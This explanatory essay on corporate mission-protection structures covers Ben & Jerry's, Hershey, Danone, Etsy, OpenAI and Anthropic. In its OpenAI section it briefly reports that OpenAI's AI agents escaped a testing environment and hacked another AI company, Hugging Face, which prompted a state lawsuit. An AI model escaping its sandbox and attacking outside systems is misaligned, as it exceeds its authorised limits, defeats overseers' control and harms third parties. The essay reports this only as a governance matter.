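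They also argue that the board exceeded its powers, because the company's historical mission concerned sustainability, philanthropy and ingredients, and its articles of incorporation call that mission "nonpartisan". But the same sentence of the articles commits the company to eliminating injustices in "local, national and international communities". A director who considered the settlements unjust could reasonably rely on those words, so the text supports both sides.

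The reaction fell mainly on Unilever. Under laws against boycotting Israel, at least half a dozen US states ordered their pension funds to sell its securities, and Zinger sued both companies. Gioino (2026), in *Anthropic is about to sell a safety mission Wall Street can veto*, puts the states' sales at almost $1 billion and the fall in Unilever's market value over the following months at $20 billion to $26 billion. The fall in market value is a poor measure of what the ice-cream decision cost, because Unilever also published disappointing results in the same week as the announcement, and investors reacted badly in January 2022 to its failed attempt to buy GSK's consumer-health business.

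In June 2022 Unilever settled with Zinger by transferring permanent rights to sell the ice cream in Israel and the occupied territories under Hebrew and Arabic versions of the name. These rights replaced a license that had eighteen months left when the directors tried to end it.

Fried and Reiter call this "double trouble" because the directors harmed investors and achieved the opposite of the directors' own aims. Their paper is the most detailed account of the dispute and is critical of the directors. Fried was an expert witness in a related private arbitration, as the paper discloses.

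The directors failed to stop the sales, but they won concessions from Unilever. They sued in July 2022, saying the company had given away trademark rights that were theirs to protect, and settled that December. Unilever acknowledged their authority over the social mission and promised $5 million for human-rights groups that Mittal would choose, subject to Unilever's reasonable consent. It later agreed to pay $2 million a year for at least ten years to support Palestinian almond farmers. Fried and Reiter say the directors used their power to hold up the company and extract funds for favored recipients, while the directors would say they were pursuing the mission by other means.

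### The owner rewrites the bylaws

The settlement led to another dispute. Unilever rejected the first two groups that Mittal chose, and in March 2024 an arbitrator found its refusal reasonable. In November 2024 the independent directors sued again, accusing Unilever of blocking donations and censoring statements about Gaza. They later accused it of suppressing criticism of President Trump and of forcing out the chief executive, David Stever, for cooperating with them. Unilever denied censoring anyone and said Stever had resigned voluntarily.

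Unilever also paid about $5 million a year to the Ben & Jerry's Foundation, the company's charitable arm. The 2000 agreement guaranteed charitable contributions for only ten years, but Unilever continued the payments until 2025, when it stopped them, saying the foundation's trustees had resisted basic oversight. According to Reuters' *Ben & Jerry’s Foundation may suspend operations after funding cut* (2026), an audit backed by Unilever found weak financial controls and governance. The foundation disputes this and says earlier audits raised no such concerns.

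In December 2025 Unilever spun off its ice-cream brands as The Magnum Ice Cream Company, keeping just under 20 percent of the shares. During the separation, Magnum amended Ben & Jerry's bylaws to limit independent directors to nine years, counting years already served, which immediately made Mittal and two others ineligible. Magnum also required directors to sign its new code of conduct, and in January 2026 the remaining independent directors resigned rather than sign. Of the eight sitting members, only two remained, both appointed by the owner.

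The directors argue that these changes amounted to removals, which the 2000 agreement forbids without a request from a majority of the independent directors. Unilever maintains that the changes lawfully applied the governance rules, according to BakeryAndSnacks' *Ben & Jerry’s and Unilever’s court battle enters a decisive phase* (2026). No court has yet decided who is right. If Magnum wins, an owner that can't dismiss independent directors can get the same result by changing the qualifications for the job.

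### Who can sue for Ben & Jerry's?

On August 21, 2026, Judge Kevin Castel of the federal court in Manhattan dismissed seven of the ten claims in the 2024 suit and part of an eighth. Claims Journal's *Judge Narrows Ben & Jerry's Lawsuit Accusing Unilever of Silencing Social Activism* (2026) reports that he did so mainly because the 2000 agreement did not allow the independent directors or the foundation to sue on the company's behalf. Castel acknowledged that this was "in tension" with the authority the agreement gave the board. But he held that the board's powers were "limited and outlined exhaustively" and did not include a right to sue for Ben & Jerry's, according to DairyReporter's *Judge dismisses most of Ben & Jerry’s claims against Unilever* (2026).

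The directors had warned that this reading would make their rights "illusory", because those rights would depend on Unilever policing itself. That seems a fair description of the result, although Castel was interpreting a contract and did not rule on whether Unilever had censored anyone. The directors can still pursue two kinds of claim, a challenge to the new eligibility rules and a suit in their own names over money they say Unilever still owes under the 2022 settlement. Magnum has replaced Unilever as the main defendant.

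Five days after the ruling, Ben & Jerry's named three new independent directors and signaled that it would replace the foundation entirely. Cohen said in *Ben & Jerry’s legacy hits bumpy patch with latest turn in corporate saga* (Wells-Spackman, 2026) that the company had appointed the directors improperly and was undermining the independence of its social mission. A spokesperson answered that the appointments gave the company the governance the merger agreement required.

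Magnum went further on September 4 with counterclaims accusing Mittal of abusive conduct, appointing friends to the board and steering about $350,000 from the foundation to the Oakland Institute, according to Claims Journal's *Magnum Says Ben & Jerry's Chair Fostered Toxic Culture* (2026). Mittal's lawyers call this a campaign to intimidate her over her advocacy for Palestinians, and she is suing for defamation. Both sides' claims are allegations, but they point to a weakness in a board that picks its own members. If the independent directors behaved badly, nobody outside their majority had clear authority to remove them.

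The case was still going in December 2026. *Ben & Jerry's Foundation says it will shut down amid legal dispute* (Alfred, 2026) reports that Magnum evicted the foundation's three employees from company offices in July. The foundation says it will close at the end of the year. Magnum calls the foundation's account a "mischaracterization". The business has not suffered much. *The CEO running Ben & Jerry's while its cofounder campaigns against the owner* (Brady, 2026) reports that sales grew 9 percent over the first three quarters of 2026, and that the chief executive, Jochanan Senf, still talks of running the company for a social mission as well as for profit. Senf's team and a board that the independent directors did not choose now decide what that mission includes.

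### Hershey's trustees try to sell

At Ben & Jerry's, the owner wanted to end the powers that the guardians wanted to keep. At the chocolate maker Hershey in 2002, the guardians themselves wanted to sell the company.

In 1909 Milton Hershey set up a trust for a school for orphans in his company town in Pennsylvania, and he later gave it his stock. By 2002 the trust held about 31 percent of Hershey's shares and 77 percent of the votes, so nobody could buy the company without its consent. But the lock was there to protect the school, and the trustees could decide the school no longer needed the company. More than half of the trust's money was in a single stock, a serious risk for any charity. In July 2002 news broke that the trustees were looking for a buyer, and the chewing-gum maker Wrigley eventually offered about $12.5 billion.

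Workers, former pupils and much of the town protested. Pennsylvania's attorney general, Mike Fisher, who was running for governor, used his office's authority over charities to go to court to stop the sale. He argued that it would harm the community around the school. In September a judge temporarily blocked any deal, and the trustees soon voted 10 to 7 to abandon the sale. Pennsylvania then passed a law that made it harder for the trust to give up control.

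Klick and Sitkoff (2008), in *Agency Costs, Charitable Trusts, and Corporate Control*, estimated the cost of blocking the sale by measuring how far Hershey's share price moved beyond what the wider market would have predicted. News of the possible sale raised the price by more than 25 percent, from $62.50 to $78.30, and news of the cancellation lowered it by nearly 12 percent. They conclude that blocking the sale destroyed about $2.7 billion of shareholder wealth, including roughly $850 million that belonged to the trust and could have been spent on poor children.

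The estimate is good evidence that investors wanted a sale, but weaker evidence that society lost $2.7 billion, because a buyer may pay a high price partly because it expects to close factories, which would hurt the town. Klick and Sitkoff think the old ownership was inefficient and that ending it would have left people better off overall. Keeping Hershey independent did not guarantee the jobs protesters had marched for. In 2007 the company announced 1,500 job cuts and a new factory in Mexico.

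The trust's votes gave Hershey strong protection from outsiders but none from the trustees. A public official protected the company from them, for the sake of a town that the trust's founding document did not name as its beneficiary.

### Danone removes its chief executive

Danone, the French partner in Muhammad Yunus's yogurt business in Bangladesh, had no trust and no guardians. In June 2020 its chief executive, Emmanuel Faber, who had helped start the yogurt business, persuaded shareholders to make Danone a *société à mission*, with more than 99 percent of votes in favor. Faber told them they had toppled a statue of Milton Friedman, the economist who argued that a company's social responsibility is to increase its profits.

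The pandemic then hurt sales of bottled water in restaurants and other places outside the home. Danone's shares did worse than those of its main rivals, and in November 2020 Faber announced up to 2,000 job cuts. Two investment firms, Bluebell Capital and Artisan Partners, called for a change of leadership, although Artisan held only about 3 percent of the shares and Bluebell much less. On March 14, 2021, nine months after the vote, the board removed Faber as chairman and chief executive.

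Danone kept the social and environmental objectives, mission committee and outside verifier that the status protects by law, and it could not have dropped the objectives without another shareholder vote to change the articles. But the committee had no vote on who ran the company, and shareholders who had approved the mission could still press the board to dismiss the person most identified with it.

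There is little evidence that Faber was removed as a punishment for having a mission, as critics of stakeholder capitalism often claim. The investors complained mainly about poor returns and about one person holding both top jobs, and they did not ask Danone to give up its status. A chief executive with the same financial results and no mission might well have been removed too. Still, the case shows that shareholders' near-unanimous support for a purpose, in a year when it seems to cost nothing, is a poor guide to what they will tolerate later.

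### Etsy gives up its certificate

Etsy, an American online marketplace for handmade goods, had even less protection. B Lab certified it as a B Corp in 2012, and it went public in 2015 as an ordinary Delaware corporation. To stay certified, it would have to become a public benefit corporation (PBC), which still required a two-thirds vote in 2017.

By May 2017 Etsy was losing money and its shares traded below their 2015 offering price. That month a hedge fund with about 2 percent of the stock publicly demanded lower costs and a possible sale, and private-equity investors were buying shares. The board replaced the chief executive, Chad Dickerson, with Josh Silverman, and within two months Etsy had announced that it would cut more than a fifth of its staff. Later that year it decided not to become a public benefit corporation and let its B Corp certification lapse.

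B Lab's requirement to change legal form at least forced Etsy's new managers to decide openly whether to keep the commitment, when they might otherwise have quietly dropped it. Converting to a PBC might not have saved Dickerson's job or the staff's, since stockholders still elect a PBC's board. Etsy's share price recovered strongly under Silverman, which investors took as proof that the old management had been wasteful, but the recovery is weak evidence of whether sellers or employees were better off.

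### When the founders' documents met other people's plans

The dispute at Danone came within a year, but elsewhere years passed before anyone tested these commitments, and most of the people in the dispute had not designed them. Mittal joined Ben & Jerry's board eight years after the sale to Unilever, and Magnum did not exist as a company when Unilever signed the agreement. Milton Hershey had been dead for more than half a century when his trustees tried to sell. The drafters had tried to protect the purpose from threats they could imagine, such as a buyer lowering the quality of the ice cream, and their terms were of little help when the dispute was about a foreign occupation or the risk of holding too much of one stock.

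Day-to-day control mattered a great deal. Ben & Jerry's directors had a written right to block uses of the trademark, but their chief executive, whom Unilever had appointed, could change their announcement, Unilever could transfer the Israeli business, and Magnum could rewrite the bylaws and evict the foundation. The directors got their best results by bargaining, which kept a factory open and won payments for Palestinian farmers. Even those payments are now in dispute, because the directors had to rely on Unilever to send the money.

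The formal documents still mattered when someone had legal standing to use them. Pennsylvania's attorney general stopped a $12.5 billion sale of Hershey in a few weeks despite owning no stock in the company. Ben & Jerry's independent directors held nearly all of its board seats, but after almost two years in court they learned that they could not sue on the company's behalf.

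## How did OpenAI move from charity to public benefit corporation?

The independent directors of Ben & Jerry's could not dismiss their chief executive. OpenAI's directors could, and in November 2023 they dismissed Sam Altman, but he was back in the job within five days. OpenAI was then on its second legal structure. It started in 2015 as a charity, added a company with capped returns in 2019, and in 2025 turned that company into a public benefit corporation (PBC). The answers to the four questions changed along the way:

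| | Charity (2015) | Charity with a capped-profit company (2019) | Foundation with a PBC (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who receives the profit? | No private person | Investors and staff up to a cap, then the charity | All stockholders, including the foundation, with no cap |
| Who appoints the directors? | The charity's directors choose their successors | The charity's directors choose their successors and control the company | The foundation's directors choose their successors and the PBC's directors |
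| Who can change the purpose? | The charity's directors | The charity's directors | The PBC, with the foundation's consent and notice to two attorneys general |
| Who can enforce it? | The attorneys general of Delaware and California | The same attorneys general, through the charity | The same attorneys general and, in part, large stockholders |

### A charity with nothing to sell

OpenAI's certificate of incorporation, filed in Delaware in December 2015, created a corporation without stock. Its purpose was to fund the research, development and distribution of AI technology for the public's benefit, and to release that technology openly where appropriate. The certificate ruled out private gain and dedicated the assets permanently to charity. Unlike investors in a social business, who can recover their original investment, donors to OpenAI could not get their gifts back.

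The directors could amend the purpose, and they later did. They kept the ban on private gain but dropped the aim of open release. *An Open Letter*, from the Not For Private Gain campaign against OpenAI's restructuring, quotes the newer wording, "to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity". OpenAI defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as highly autonomous systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work. The attorneys general of Delaware, where OpenAI is incorporated, and California, where it operates, had the clearest authority to object.

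OpenAI's founders announced $1 billion in pledges, but donors gave only about $130 million in the early years, including $38 million from Elon Musk, according to OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026). By 2019, OpenAI's leaders expected to need billions of dollars for computing power and staff.

### Returns of up to a hundred times

In March 2019 the charity created a company that could sell stakes to investors and award stakes to staff. The charity managed the company through a subsidiary. Investors got no vote on directors and signed terms that put OpenAI's mission ahead of their returns. Only a minority of the charity's directors could own stakes, and those who did could not vote when investors' interests might conflict with the mission. Microsoft invested $1 billion that July and had committed about $13 billion by 2023.

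The new element was a cap on returns, which OpenAI set at 100 times the investment for its first investors and said would be lower for later ones. An early investor who put in $10 million could receive at most:

$10 million × 100 = $1 billion

If the stake earned $600 million, the investor would keep all of it. If it earned $3 billion, the investor would keep $1 billion and the charity would get the other $2 billion. In Yunus's social business, investors can recover only what they put in, so the same investor would get back $10 million and the company would keep the rest.

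A cap of 100 times the original investment left almost all of the financial incentive to invest, since an investor who reached it in ten years would have earned about 58 percent a year. Below the cap, investors had the same interest in growth as the shareholders of any other start-up. The cap was meant for an extreme case, in which AGI made OpenAI richer than any company in history and the charity collected the excess on everyone's behalf. In the meantime, it gave OpenAI no reason to sell less or move more slowly, so OpenAI relied on the charity's board to restrain the company.

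### Five days in November 2023

On November 17, 2023, four of the board's six members, Adam D'Angelo, Tasha McCauley, Ilya Sutskever and Helen Toner, voted to remove Altman as chief executive and director. They also removed Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, as chair. Their public statement gave one reason, that Altman "was not consistently candid in his communications with the board".

The four directors had the legal power to dismiss the chief executive, appoint another and choose new directors. They appointed two interim chief executives over the following days. Microsoft, the largest investor, had no seat on the board and learned of the dismissal minutes before the public did. The investors could not vote to reverse it because they had no voting rights.

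But the board could not make anyone keep working or investing. Investors pressed for Altman's return. Thrive Capital had been about to lead a purchase of employees' shares that valued OpenAI at $86 billion, and that deal was now in doubt. Microsoft offered jobs to Altman and Brockman, then to any colleagues who wanted to follow. More than 700 of about 770 employees, including Sutskever, signed a letter threatening to move to Microsoft unless the board resigned. The threat was credible because Microsoft already supplied OpenAI's computing power and had a license to much of its technology, so the staff could have continued nearly the same work there.

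The directors could have kept legal control of a company that was losing nearly all its staff. Toner reportedly told executives that letting the company collapse could be consistent with the mission. But the board agreed to Altman's return, and Toner, McCauley and Sutskever gave up their seats. D'Angelo stayed and was joined by Bret Taylor, a former co-chief executive of the software company Salesforce, and Lawrence Summers, a former US Treasury secretary.

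The evidence is mixed on whether profit defeated safety in these events, as people often claim. The law firm WilmerHale reviewed Altman's dismissal for the new board. According to OpenAI's March 2024 summary, the firm found that the dismissal resulted from a breakdown of trust, not a dispute about product safety or the pace of development, and that Altman's conduct had not required removal. Toner later said that Altman had repeatedly withheld information from the board, which, if true, would have made it impossible for the board to oversee safety. The directors gave no examples at the time, so employees had little to weigh against their loyalty to Altman and the value of their shares.

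Whatever the reason for the dismissal, it showed how much the board depended on Microsoft and the staff. To use a power like this, a guardian needs a case that employees will accept and a way to keep the company running if some of them leave, and OpenAI's board had prepared neither.

The advocacy group Public Citizen argued in a letter to the attorneys general that since November 2023 the charity had operated as "little more than a rubber stamp" for the company. Of the four directors who voted to remove Altman, only D'Angelo is still on the board. He now sits on the committee that reviews OpenAI's models for safety, according to Inside Philanthropy.

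### A plan to end the charity's control

In December 2024 OpenAI proposed turning the capped-profit company into a public benefit corporation. The charity would exchange its control for shares and spend the proceeds on causes such as health care, education and science. OpenAI said it needed far more capital than it had expected, and that investors providing such sums wanted ordinary equity. Some had already written this into their terms. The Japanese investment group SoftBank agreed in March 2025 to lead a $40 billion investment, but could cut the amount sharply if OpenAI did not restructure by the end of the year. Investors therefore had a strong influence over who would control the company, even though they had no votes.

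Opponents objected to the charity selling its control over AGI. *An Open Letter*, by the campaign Not For Private Gain, argued that this control was so important to the charity's mission that giving it up would exceed the charity's legal powers. The campaign also pointed out that directors of the new PBC would at best have to balance the mission against stockholders' interests, and that OpenAI had not even committed to making the mission the PBC's stated benefit.

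The attorneys general could not be outvoted or bought out, and either could have sued to stop the transaction. In May 2025 the charity's board changed the plan. OpenAI (2025) told California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, that it had consulted civic leaders and both attorneys general's offices and decided that the nonprofit would "remain in control of the OpenAI enterprise" and become a large shareholder in the PBC.

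This did not satisfy the critics. Under the 2019 structure, the charity's board managed the company and could give it orders, while a controlling shareholder normally just chooses directors, who then use their own judgment. Not For Private Gain warned that reducing the charity's power over the company would also weaken the attorneys general, because their authority over OpenAI's mission comes through the charity.

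### The October 2025 conditions

OpenAI completed the change on October 28, 2025, after the attorneys general of California and Delaware agreed not to object. The California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI's Recapitalization Plan* (2025) describes an 18-month investigation and concessions on charitable assets, safety and keeping OpenAI in the state. Delaware News (2025) reports that Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, made similar commitments a condition of her approval. The charity is now called the OpenAI Foundation, and the company is OpenAI Group PBC.

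Under the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), the foundation keeps control of the PBC for as long as it holds a special class of shares, the Class N stock, which gives the foundation's board the sole power to appoint the PBC's directors. This is stronger than the special share that Mara could create at Tarn, which elects three of five directors. The foundation's board can also remove the PBC's directors, but the memorandum does not describe that power as "sole", so other stockholders may have it too.

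The PBC needs the foundation's written approval to change its stated mission, sell the company or its main assets, or give holders of other shares a vote on directors. Delaware law does not require such approval, so an ordinary PBC can abandon its mission easily.

On "safety and security issues", the PBC's directors may consider only the mission, not stockholders' financial interests or anything else. Tarn's directors, deciding whether to delay a filter that leaked arsenic in some tests, could weigh the risk to families against $3 million a year in lost profit. If Tarn's charter included OpenAI's clause, they would have to ignore the lost profit.

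The foundation's Safety and Security Committee has an "effective approval right" over the company's actions on safety and security. It can require changes to a model or halt its release, even if the model passes OpenAI's own risk thresholds. The committee's chair, Zico Kolter, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, may attend all of the PBC's board meetings but may not be one of its directors.

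The rule's scope depends on what counts as a safety issue. According to Not For Private Gain, the attorneys general's definition includes everything the committee's members do in that role, so the rule clearly covers a decision to delay a model. It is less clear whether the rule covers a military contract or advertising aimed at lonely users. OpenAI has not published the contract that gives the committee its approval right.

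The attorneys general also gained some oversight powers. The foundation must give them 21 days' notice before it agrees to a change of control, a new mission or weaker rights for the Class N shares. California can hire experts to review such a proposal at the foundation's expense, and senior people from the company must be available to Bonta's office every quarter. The PBC must publish a report on its mission at least once a year, which is stricter than what Delaware requires by default. A San Francisco court would hear any dispute over the California agreement, which OpenAI cannot end without the state's consent.

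The arrangement is a strong lock against OpenAI's investors but a much weaker one against the foundation's own directors, who could still undo it. The memorandum requires 21 days' notice if they decide to give up the Class N stock, but it doesn't provide a veto. To stop them, an attorney general would have to persuade a court that they were betraying the charity's purpose, much as Pennsylvania's did when Hershey's trustees tried to sell.

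### Twenty-six percent instead of the excess

The new structure has no cap on returns. At the time of the restructuring, the foundation held about 26 percent of the PBC, Microsoft about 27 percent, and employees and other investors the rest. *Built to benefit everyone* (Taylor, 2025), written by the chair of both boards, valued the foundation's stake at about $130 billion. The foundation also received a warrant, which gives it the right to more shares if OpenAI's share price is more than ten times higher after 15 years.

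Whether the charity gained or lost depends on how successful OpenAI becomes. Let V be everything the company ever pays to its owners, and C the total that all the caps would have allowed investors and staff to receive. Leaving aside the warrant and any later change in the 26 percent stake, the charity would receive:

- under the old structure: V − C, once V is larger than C
- under the new structure: 0.26 × V

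The two amounts are equal when V = C ÷ 0.74, or about 1.35 times C. Suppose the caps added up to $1 trillion, an invented figure. If OpenAI paid out $1 trillion, the charity would have received nothing under this simplified version of the old terms and would receive $260 billion under the new ones. If OpenAI paid out $5 trillion, the charity would have received $4 trillion under the old terms and would receive $1.3 trillion under the new ones.

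The foundation therefore gave up its claim on the profits OpenAI would make if it were extremely successful, and received a large share of its ordinary profits instead. Not For Private Gain (2026) acknowledges that this lets the foundation spend money sooner, but objects that the cap had limited investors' influence if OpenAI became exceptionally powerful. The founders had designed the cap for that situation. The warrant gives the foundation back some of the upside, but far from all of it.

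The foundation is already very rich on paper. Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026) quotes a New York Times report on the foundation's tax filing for the end of 2025, which lists $140.2 billion of equity and $26.8 billion of rights to further shares. The foundation began 2025 with about $14 million on hand and gave away about $41 million that year. In March 2026 it announced plans to spend at least $1 billion over the next year. Not For Private Gain considers this slow because it is less than 1 percent of the foundation's assets.

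This wealth may also affect how the foundation uses its control. Its stake was worth nearly $200 billion by September 2026, so a delay that lowered OpenAI's share price by 10 percent would cost it roughly $20 billion that it could have spent on curing diseases. The safety clause forbids directors to consider that loss in decisions about safety. In other decisions, the foundation has a charitable reason to want what the investors want. Novo Nordisk's foundation has a similar incentive, but OpenAI's foundation also has to put a mission ahead of the income.

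Microsoft, whose job offers had helped to defeat the board in 2023, gave up some of its rights in the 2025 deal. Fortune (2025) reports that it lost its exclusive right to supply OpenAI's computing but kept rights to confidential research methods until 2030 or the verified arrival of AGI, whichever comes first. OpenAI also agreed to buy another $250 billion of Microsoft's cloud services, so its largest outside stockholder remains a very large supplier.

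### The same people on both boards

The foundation's main power over the PBC is to replace directors who neglect the mission. But when the new structure began, every member of the foundation's board except Kolter also sat on the PBC's board, and Taylor chairs both. If the foundation's directors decided to replace the PBC's board for neglecting the mission, most of them would have to remove themselves from it.

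These directors also have two sets of duties. Suppose OpenAI could earn $2 billion a year from a product that many users come to depend on in an unhealthy way, and that its directors do not classify as a safety issue. They may weigh the $2 billion against the harm as directors of the PBC, but as directors of the foundation they owe loyalty only to the mission and must judge whether their decision at the company served it. The California agreement deals with this by requiring annual training, which the company's own compliance chief and outside lawyers provide.

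Robert Weissman of Public Citizen told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that the foundation's control "is illusory", because there was no evidence that it had ever imposed its values on the company. One practical defense of the overlap is that directors who attend the company's meetings know far more about it than outsiders would. Later evidence is also more favorable to OpenAI. Kolter testified in May 2026 that his committee had twice formally asked for a model to be delayed, had caused other delays by requesting more data, and had met no resistance. Outsiders don't know which models these were, how long the delays lasted or what they cost, so the testimony shows that the committee uses its power but not that it would prevail in a dispute with a lot of money at stake.

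The agreement gave OpenAI a year to find a second director who would serve only on the foundation's board. In July 2026 it appointed David Vélez, head of the Brazilian digital bank Nubank, and Robin Vince, head of the American bank BNY, but each joined the company's board as well as the foundation's. *OpenAI adds two banking CEOs to its board as an IPO looms* (Dina, 2026) connects the appointments to plans for a stock-market listing. Not For Private Gain adds that both men's companies are prominent OpenAI customers.

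In September the OpenAI Foundation appointed Paul Christiano to its board and safety committee. Until 2021 he led OpenAI's work on alignment, the problem of making AI systems do what people intend. He is only a non-voting observer at the PBC. The appointment appears to meet the condition about a month before the deadline. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (2026), Christiano wrote that the AI industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to reduce the risk of losing control of AI to an acceptable level. He said that joining was neither an endorsement nor a criticism of OpenAI's safety practices in particular.

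Christiano gives the committee technical expertise and one more member who does not help run the company, but he does not change who holds the majority on either board. As of September, Not For Private Gain also found no evidence that the foundation had a chief executive or staff assigned to oversee the PBC. Taylor had testified that the foundation was a "grantmaking organization" and that the PBC was the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety". The safety researchers may work at the PBC, but this is an odd way to describe a foundation that is supposed to be able to overrule it.

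### Musk's lawsuit runs out of time

Kolter and Taylor testified in *Musk v. Altman*. Musk, who left OpenAI's board in 2018 and later founded the competitor xAI, accused Altman and Brockman of breaching a charitable trust and enriching themselves by turning OpenAI toward profit. He also accused Microsoft of helping them. OpenAI called the suit an attempt to hold back a competitor.

Musk's lawsuit reached trial, which is unusual for a suit by a donor. On May 18, 2026, a nine-member jury in Oakland, California, deliberated for less than two hours and unanimously found that he had sued too late. The jury's finding was advisory, but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers accepted it and said there was so much evidence for it that she had been "prepared to dismiss on the spot", according to Fortune (2026). Musk's lawyer reserved the right to appeal.

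OpenAI won the case without a ruling that it had kept its promises as a charity. Law360's *OpenAI Beats Musk Suit Over For-Profit Restructuring* explains that the missed deadline settled both main claims. The jury therefore never considered whether Microsoft had aided a breach, or OpenAI's defense that Musk had acted improperly by trying to hire away its staff for a rival business.

During the trial, a coalition of more than 50 labor, philanthropic and civic groups asked Bonta to reopen the 2025 deal. Economic Security Project's *EyesOnOpenAI Coalition* (2026) presents the testimony as new evidence that OpenAI had abandoned its charitable mission. Unlike Musk, Bonta had a signed agreement with OpenAI and a continuing duty to supervise the foundation.

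### California goes to court

Bonta did take OpenAI to court that year over its conduct. On July 21, 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents had escaped from a testing environment and hacked into another AI company, Hugging Face. Bonta announced a formal investigation in August and served a subpoena in September (California Attorney General, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026).

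He sued on November 16, accusing OpenAI of misleading the public about safety and of creating a "public nuisance" by developing dangerous models without the necessary safeguards (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). He wants a judge to order changes and make OpenAI give up any profits from the practices he objects to. OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out for a problem every major AI developer has identified, and that it had published detailed reports, strengthened its safeguards and cooperated with his office.

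California could bring these claims, and a further one of unfair business practices, against a company with an ordinary structure and no mission. They are still relevant to the 2025 agreement, which requires OpenAI to give Bonta's office timely information about its operations. Smalley (2026) reports in *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents* that the complaint alleges OpenAI "thwarted" his investigation and answered subpoenas with little more than public material and redacted messages. If that is true, the regular meetings did not give the attorney general the information he needed when something went wrong. OpenAI disputes that it was uncooperative, and no court has ruled on the claims.

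Not For Private Gain lists the safety clause as "potentially noncompliant" because of the hack. A serious accident does not prove that directors improperly considered profit, and nobody outside OpenAI knows what they discussed or when the safety committee learned of earlier warning signs. Rules about what directors may consider generally have this weakness. An attorney general can easily check whether the foundation still holds its Class N stock, but would need minutes and messages to learn why the board approved a test.

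### Going public

OpenAI confidentially filed for a stock-market listing in June 2026 (Associated Press, *OpenAI Files Confidential SEC Paperwork for IPO*, 2026). In November, Brockman said the company expected to be ready to list in 2027 (Kitson, *OpenAI expects to be ready for an IPO in 2027*, 2026). By December, OpenAI was aiming for the first half of 2027. It was also trying to raise up to $20 billion privately at a valuation of $1.25 trillion, having lowered both figures after investors showed less interest than it had hoped (EconoTimes, *OpenAI Delays IPO to First Half of 2027 as Fundraising Continues*, 2026).

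Issuing new shares would reduce the foundation's part of the profit but not its control. If the company is worth $1.25 trillion after the sale, $20 billion of new stock would shrink a 26 percent stake to about 25.6 percent, and the foundation would still appoint every director. OpenAI could go public without changing the Class N rights, and the foundation would have to approve any new shares that carry a vote on directors. Not For Private Gain calls on OpenAI to confirm publicly that these rights and the safety committee's contract will survive the listing.

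A listing would also make it much easier for stockholders to sue over how directors balance their duties, because the value of the shares they must together hold to sue would fall from $25 billion, at that valuation, to $2 million. Some of those stockholders may care about the mission, but many more will have bought the shares to make money. If they think the directors are being too cautious, they could argue in court that a decision was not really about safety, and that the directors should therefore have considered the stockholders' interests.

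## How is Anthropic's mission protected, and who can undo it?

Anthropic went public before OpenAI. *As Anthropic Goes Public* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reports that its shares began trading on November 19, 2026. Like OpenAI's company, Anthropic is a public benefit corporation (PBC), but it has no charity above it. A trust with no stake in the profits elects most of its directors. Since the listing, its seven co-founders have controlled just over half of the votes on most other matters.

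### A trust that earns nothing from Anthropic

Anthropic gave the Long-Term Benefit Trust its powers in 2023, at the end of a fundraising round. It is a purpose trust, like the one that controls Patagonia. It has seats for five trustees, who serve one-year terms and elect their own successors. They have no financial interest in the company.

The trust's power comes from a special class of stock, Class T, which pays no dividends but lets the trust elect and remove certain directors. Mara could give a clean-water trust much the same right with a special share in Tarn Filters. Anthropic phased in its trust's right. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023) explains that the trust would elect one of five directors at first, then two, and eventually three, as time passed and Anthropic reached certain milestones. The board has since grown to seven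 seats, and the trust can now elect four of the directors.

According to the same article, the designers wanted to commit Anthropic to safety and responsibility while still letting investors profit. The PBC form alone would have allowed directors to put safety ahead of profit, but stockholders would have chosen those directors. The trust lets people who gain nothing from a higher share price choose most of the directors.

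In April 2026 Vas Narasimhan, chief executive of the drugmaker Novartis, joined the board, and Anthropic announced that the trust's appointees now formed a majority. Anthropic had not mentioned the trust when it announced that Chris Liddell, a former White House official, had become a director, so it was not obvious who the appointees were. Some observers suspected that Anthropic was counting its president and co-founder, Daniela Amodei, as one of them.

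In *Anthropic's corporate structure*, the pseudonymous loops (2026) matches the directors to the seats in the charter that Anthropic amended in September 2026. Holders of common stock elected two directors, Daniela Amodei and her brother Dario, the chief executive. Investors with preferred stock, the kind that venture capital firms usually buy, elected Yasmin Razavi. The other four seats belonged to the trust, so by elimination it must have chosen Liddell, as well as Narasimhan and the Netflix co-founder Reed Hastings.

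The trust's fourth board seat was empty because Jay Kreps had resigned in May and the trust had not replaced him by early October. The trust was entitled to elect a majority of the board but had elected only three of the six sitting directors. Under the charter, the chief executive could break a tie unless he had a conflict of interest, so for more than four months the trust's directors could not have outvoted the others.

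### Five classes of stock

Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which it filed in October before selling shares to the public, divides its stock into five classes:

| Class | Main holders | Right to profit? | Votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | The public, founders and other investors | Yes | One per share, but never more than 49.9% of the general vote |
| F | The seven co-founders, through a jointly owned company | No | 50.1% of the general vote |
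| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | No | Elects and removes a majority of the directors |
| E | Employees other than the co-founders | No | Certain limited matters only |
| N | Mostly business partners, including Amazon and Google | Yes | None, unless the law requires a vote |

The general vote covers ordinary stockholder decisions, including electing the directors the trust does not choose. Class F is a single share, and Anthropic cannot dilute it by issuing more stock.

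The founders' votes far exceed their financial stake. *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that each of the seven founders owns about 240 million Class A shares, and that 846.8 million shares amount to about 5 percent of the company. By that ratio, the founders together own roughly 10 percent. Each has pledged to give away 80 percent of their stock. If they all do, they will own about 2 percent of Anthropic and still have 50.1 percent of the general vote.

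No founder controls the share alone. If most of the founders cannot agree on how to vote it, its votes divide in the same proportions as the Class A votes. If Class A holders vote 60 to 40 in favor of a proposal, the share's votes split the same way and the proposal passes. Public stockholders can therefore decide a question when the founders are deadlocked.

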